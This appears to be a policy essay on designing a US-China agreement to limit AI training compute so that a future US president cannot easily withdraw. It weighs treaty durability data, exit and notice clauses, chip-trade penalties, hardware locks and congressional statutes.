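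Support in Washington for talking to China does not follow party lines very closely. Semafor reported that Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, favoured a dialogue that might lead to "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Interest from both parties could lower the chance that a change of president alone would end an agreement, but it would not protect one that both parties came to believe China was breaking.

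## How could an AI agreement be made harder to abandon?

Good drafting can slow a president's withdrawal from an AI agreement and make it less attractive, but no wording can stop a president who is determined to leave. The most useful safeguards are probably a notice period of about a year and an act of Congress that limits AI developers directly, whether or not the agreement survives. Choosing an Article II treaty over an executive agreement may help less than one would infer from the statistics.

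### Do treaties last longer?

American treaties tend to outlast executive agreements. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) tracked 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012, using the State Department's list of agreements in force and an annual guide that shows which ones have been removed from it. Five percent were treaties, which Nyarko identified by the document number each one receives when it goes to the Senate. About 20 percent of the agreements ended during the period.

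Most of the agreements were still in force when the data stopped, so nobody knew how long they would eventually last. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and Nyarko borrowed their method, survival analysis. The main model, in simplified form, is:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the risk that an agreement ends in year *t* if it has lasted until then, and *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk at that age. The value of *x* is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and *β* measures how much being a treaty changes the risk. The full model adds similar terms for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and that president's strength in the Senate.

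In a working draft, Nyarko estimated that, for agreements made when the president had weak Senate support, a treaty's risk of ending in any given year was about 27 percent of a comparable executive agreement's (*β* = −1.315; exp(*β*) ≈ 0.27). For agreements made with stronger support, the figure was 31 percent. This fits the theory that a president who makes a treaty despite strong political obstacles must be serious about it, but the difference is small and Nyarko calls this part of the evidence preliminary.

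The draft gives a typical treaty from 1982 a 15 percent chance of ending by 2012, against 50 percent for an executive agreement. These figures look like cumulative hazards, which add up the yearly risks and so overstate the chance that an agreement ends. As probabilities, they are about 14 and 39 percent, which nearly matches the draft's survival curves. The gap is still large, but the "typical" agreement in this comparison is a defence agreement with Mexico, and only 1 percent of defence agreements were treaties.

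A more serious difficulty is that agreements often end because they have fulfilled their purpose. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not account for how long governments meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements arranged sales of surplus American crops, and both sides expected to replace them every few years. The United States and Taiwan made four such agreements between 1957 and 1967, changing the products and amounts each time. Nyarko's method would count the end of each one as a failure, although the cooperation continued. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed end date.

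Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs* that the State Department's list also doesn't show who ended an agreement or why. The United States or its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have agreed on a replacement. Agreements that nobody uses any more can stay on the list for years.

Nyarko's data cannot show whether Senate approval makes agreements last or whether presidents and senators choose the treaty form for agreements they already expect to last. The data also omit the withdrawals that most resemble a possible withdrawal from an AI agreement. The ABM Treaty dates from 1972, too early to be included, and the UN climate convention would count as an agreement that lasted because the United States did not give notice of withdrawal until 2026. A partner might still reasonably prefer a treaty, since the 67 senators who voted for it are likely to include some of the next president's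 allies.

### Why governments write exit clauses

About 70 percent of international agreements have a withdrawal clause, according to research by Koremenos that Nyarko cites. Such a clause lets a later president leave lawfully, whatever form the agreement takes. A country worried about an American exit might therefore consider refusing to include one.

The usual objection to restricting withdrawal is that fewer governments would join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that a right to leave insures each member against being trapped if others quit or circumstances change. It also cites Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) for the point that long notice periods discourage free-riding. Members can comply with less fear if nobody else can leave suddenly and exploit their restraint.

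Exit terms vary widely between treaties. Huikuri (2023) notes that a country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves. Lawyers call the second kind of term a survival clause. An AI agreement could include one that, for instance, gave inspectors access to a former member's data centres for five years after it left. But survival clauses work for investors partly because investors can take a government to arbitration and win money, and inspectors sent home by a president would have no comparable remedy.

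Governments seem to choose exit clauses to suit the problem they face. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites Koremenos's finding that long notice periods are more likely in agreements with "enforcement problems", where members are tempted to break the rules. Long waiting periods, during which nobody may give notice, are more likely when the worry is that a government will later go back on its own promise.

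To be sure of lasting into the next presidency, the waiting period for leaving a US-China limit on AI would have to be at least four years, a year longer than the one in the Paris Agreement. That is a long time to stay bound if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

### How much notice?

Finke designed exit terms around that danger. The proposal assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, but that some weaker AI powers have stayed out. The agreement would last five years, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society and AI systems that escape human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave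 early, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

Finke based the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and assumed that a country outside the agreement already has enough chips for a training run at the cap and has just begun to build. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take twelve months. Finke says the right period could change if construction speeds up, or if members can reliably detect or prevent such a build-up. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

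But suppose no outsider is catching up, and a new American president simply dislikes the agreement. The United States could give notice and start building a data centre on the same day, and both the notice period and the construction might end four months later. China would have those four months to reassemble staff, chips and electricity for a programme it had wound down in good faith. A longer notice period would give the remaining countries more time to prepare, but it would also delay a country that needed to leave quickly because of a real emergency.

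The agreement could require four months' notice to withdraw after a specified event, such as an outsider's training run above the cap, and a year's notice to withdraw for any other reason. This would work badly if the departing government could decide for itself whether the event had happened, as President Bush could under the ABM Treaty. The agreement could also let the other members start preparing as soon as they receive notice, while the departing country stays under inspection until the notice period ends. Withdrawing would then give a rival a head start, which might deter a president more than the wait itself.

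The clause also has to specify what happens if a country takes back its notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice just before the withdrawal was due to take effect. When it announced in 2003 that it was leaving, it claimed that only one day of the old notice period remained. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

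If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke's model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and barred members from leaving for about fourteen years. Finke considers it a relative success but notes that several members broke its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice that it would leave. A government that cannot leave may cheat instead, and secret AI training would be much harder to spot than a battleship.

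### Making a departing country pay

The most detailed proposal for a US-China agreement relies more on consequences than on notice of withdrawal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

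The ban would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. The conditions for lifting it could include years of success in making AI systems do what people intend and a single AI project under international monitoring.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would be refused by default. A country that left would therefore lose its easiest source of chips. Chip-making equipment would face stricter rules, because a country might join, build up its industry and then leave with factories that could keep making chips for many years. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each equipment transfer and would consider the risk that the buyer might withdraw. The council could also cap yearly chip production so that no member could stockpile enough to gain a large lead after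 leaving.

The draft lets members take "protective actions" against any state that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. This applies whether or not the state belongs to the agreement, so leaving would not give a country permission to build superintelligence. Members would normally start with sanctions, but could use sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

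These penalties would probably deter smaller countries from leaving much more effectively than they would deter the United States. Strikes on American data centres would risk a nuclear war, so the threat is hard to believe. The trade penalty is more realistic. Scher and colleagues point out that a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. If Taiwan and the Netherlands enforced the rules, the United States would struggle to add computing power after leaving. But both would have to punish a country they rely on for their defence, and the chips already in American data centres would keep working.

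Technical locks on AI chips could help enforce an agreement without relying on allies' willingness to act. The draft would allow mechanisms that let the council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. Finke mentions proposals in which countries hold keys to one another's AI hardware. A new president could not unlock such chips just by signing an order. However, the technology is immature, and Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass current versions. Each government would also be giving its main rival the power to shut down part of its economy.

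Destroying the chips and dismantling the factories would slow an exit far more, because a country might then need a decade or longer to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI. Their agreement would leave a lot of hardware running, so it depends heavily on inspectors knowing where the chips are and what they are used for.

### Binding the president at home

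Congress could copy the NATO withdrawal statute and forbid a president to withdraw unilaterally from an AI agreement, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether such a ban is constitutional. Congress would do best to include the ban in the act that approves the agreement, because the president would want the agreement and would have to accept the ban to get it. China could ask for a term that delays the agreement from taking effect until Congress has passed the act.

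Such an act could also improve on the NATO law by authorising a lawsuit in advance and by forbidding officials to license or fund any training run above the limit while the agreement was in force. This would make it harder for a president to remain in the agreement while ignoring what the US had promised. A later Congress could still repeal the ban, but usually only with 60 votes in the Senate.

A law aimed at developers could do more. Congress could make it illegal to train a model above the agreed limit without a licence, and state that the rule stays in force even if the United States leaves the agreement. Helfer notes a similar argument about a 1976 agreement that allowed appeals from Nauru's supreme court to Australia's High Court. After Nauru's government ended the agreement, one commentator argued that the statute implementing it was still law.

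But a president can decline to enforce a statute. In 2024, Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. From January 2025, President Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and the app stayed available. An AI developer with close ties to the White House might also hope to avoid enforcement.

Even so, the developer would be taking a risk. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a company that broke the law early in one presidency could be charged in the next. The president could remove that threat with a pardon, so Congress could add large civil penalties, which a pardon for a crime would not normally cancel, and let rival companies sue if they lost business because of the violation. Lawyers, insurers and lenders would then have their own reasons to advise against the training run.

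If the agreement collapsed, this safeguard would leave American companies under the limit while Chinese ones were free of it. Congress could write the law to lift the limit automatically if China exceeded it, and to provide for a quick congressional vote on lifting it in other cases. Without such provisions, the law would be hard to pass and probably unwise.

### A president who wants out in January 2029

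Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. A president who opposes the limit takes office on 20 January 2029 and acts against it that day. The agreement is already in force, has no waiting period and doesn't require the president to prove that anything has changed. The table compares four forms that the limit might take. The NATO-style statute also requires legislators' approval and the 180-day warning to Congress.

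| Form of the limit | President obeys every rule | President gives notice but ignores the statute | President ignores the notice period too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Out on 20 January 2029 | No statute to ignore | No binding notice period to ignore |
| Executive agreement, four months' notice | Out on 20 May 2029 | No statute to ignore | Breach possible from 20 January 2029 |
| Treaty, one year's notice | Out on 20 January 2030 | No statute to ignore | Breach possible from 20 January 2029 |
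| The same treaty with a NATO-style statute | Out on 19 July 2030 with approval; no exit without it | Out on 20 January 2030, unless a court intervenes | Breach possible from 20 January 2029 |

The statute matters most if the president obeys it and legislators refuse to approve withdrawal, because the United States then stays in the agreement. If they approve at once, the statute adds only 180 days. If the president defies it, the statute may add no time, because China would have little basis for rejecting the withdrawal notice and American courts might not rule within the year.

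The last column describes a breach of the agreement, not an exit from it, and China could respond by suspending its own compliance. The dates are the earliest possible. A developer would need a large group of chips ready for training, and assembling that group could take weeks or months if the agreement had spread the chips among monitored sites with slow connections. A separate law against unlicensed training would add legal risk for the developer in every row, including the memorandum's.

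Every lawful exit in the table could be complete before the congressional elections of November 2030, so voters could not elect a more sympathetic Congress first. A notice period protects them more late in a presidency, when the next president may take office in time to cancel the notice. If the agreement required a year's notice, a successor who took office on 20 January 2033 could cancel any notice given after 20 January 2032. If it required four months, the successor could cancel only a notice given after 20 September 2032.

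### Could it win 67 votes in the Senate?

A treaty offers no protection unless the Senate approves it. The Senate approved only 19 treaties during President Obama's eight years in office, according to Nyarko, whose data include 524 executive agreements from Obama's first term alone. Under every president in the study, approving a treaty required votes from both parties. Approval would be especially hard to win for a treaty with China that strictly limited a leading American industry.

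But most of the safeguards do not need a treaty. Congress could approve a binding agreement by an ordinary act, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and put the exit ban and the rules for developers in the same act. Getting 60 votes would still be difficult, but it would be more realistic than getting 67, and the House would also take part.

China might accept this. Swaine found that scholars usually rely on weak examples when they argue that foreign governments value the Senate's approval as a sign of commitment. In the case of SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, the Senate insisted on the treaty form. Russia wanted the Moscow Treaty of 2002 to be binding, but the demand for a vote came from American senators.

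If even an ordinary act is out of reach, the two governments could start smaller. Scher and colleagues propose building their agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and openness. For example, a memorandum on reporting large training runs would give officials practice in checking each other's claims. It would also be very easy to abandon, so neither side should make large or irreversible sacrifices in return for it.

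### Is an easy exit better while AI changes so fast?

A limit that makes sense one year may be useless or needlessly strict a few years later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. At that rate, developers could stay within an unchanged limit and, after four years, build AI that would once have taken 81 times as much computing power (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The limit would then be far too loose. If researchers had found reliable ways to make powerful AI safe, it might instead be too strict. A president who inherited the limit could have good reasons to want a different one.

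These are better reasons for revising an agreement than for leaving it. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to the limits while the agreement was in force, and would restrict research into more efficient training so that the limits stayed meaningful for longer. They would require only a small number of governments to approve a change, because a rule that needed approval from 100 countries might never keep up.

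A fixed term is another way to allow for change. Koremenos argues that when the future is very uncertain, governments may keep a short promise more reliably than a permanent one. Coffee exporters disagreed in 1962 about how to divide the world market, because Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their large shares while African production was growing fast. They settled on a fixed-term agreement and later renegotiated the quotas. The cooperation continued even though Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one.

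A fixed term creates risks when it ends. Finke expects that AI developers who thought an agreement would lapse would prepare for a burst of activity afterwards, and that interest groups would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. A five-year agreement that began in July 2028 would expire in July 2033, six months after a presidential inauguration, and the new president could end it by doing nothing. If renewal were automatic unless a government objected a year in advance, a government that wanted to leave would at least have to act openly.

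None of this would help much in the emergency Finke describes, in which a country outside the agreement is a few months from a dangerous training run. Washington and Beijing might not agree on a revision in time, and a government that could not leave lawfully would probably break the limit anyway. Allowing a quick exit in that case, conditional on evidence both sides could check, would be worth some loss of durability.
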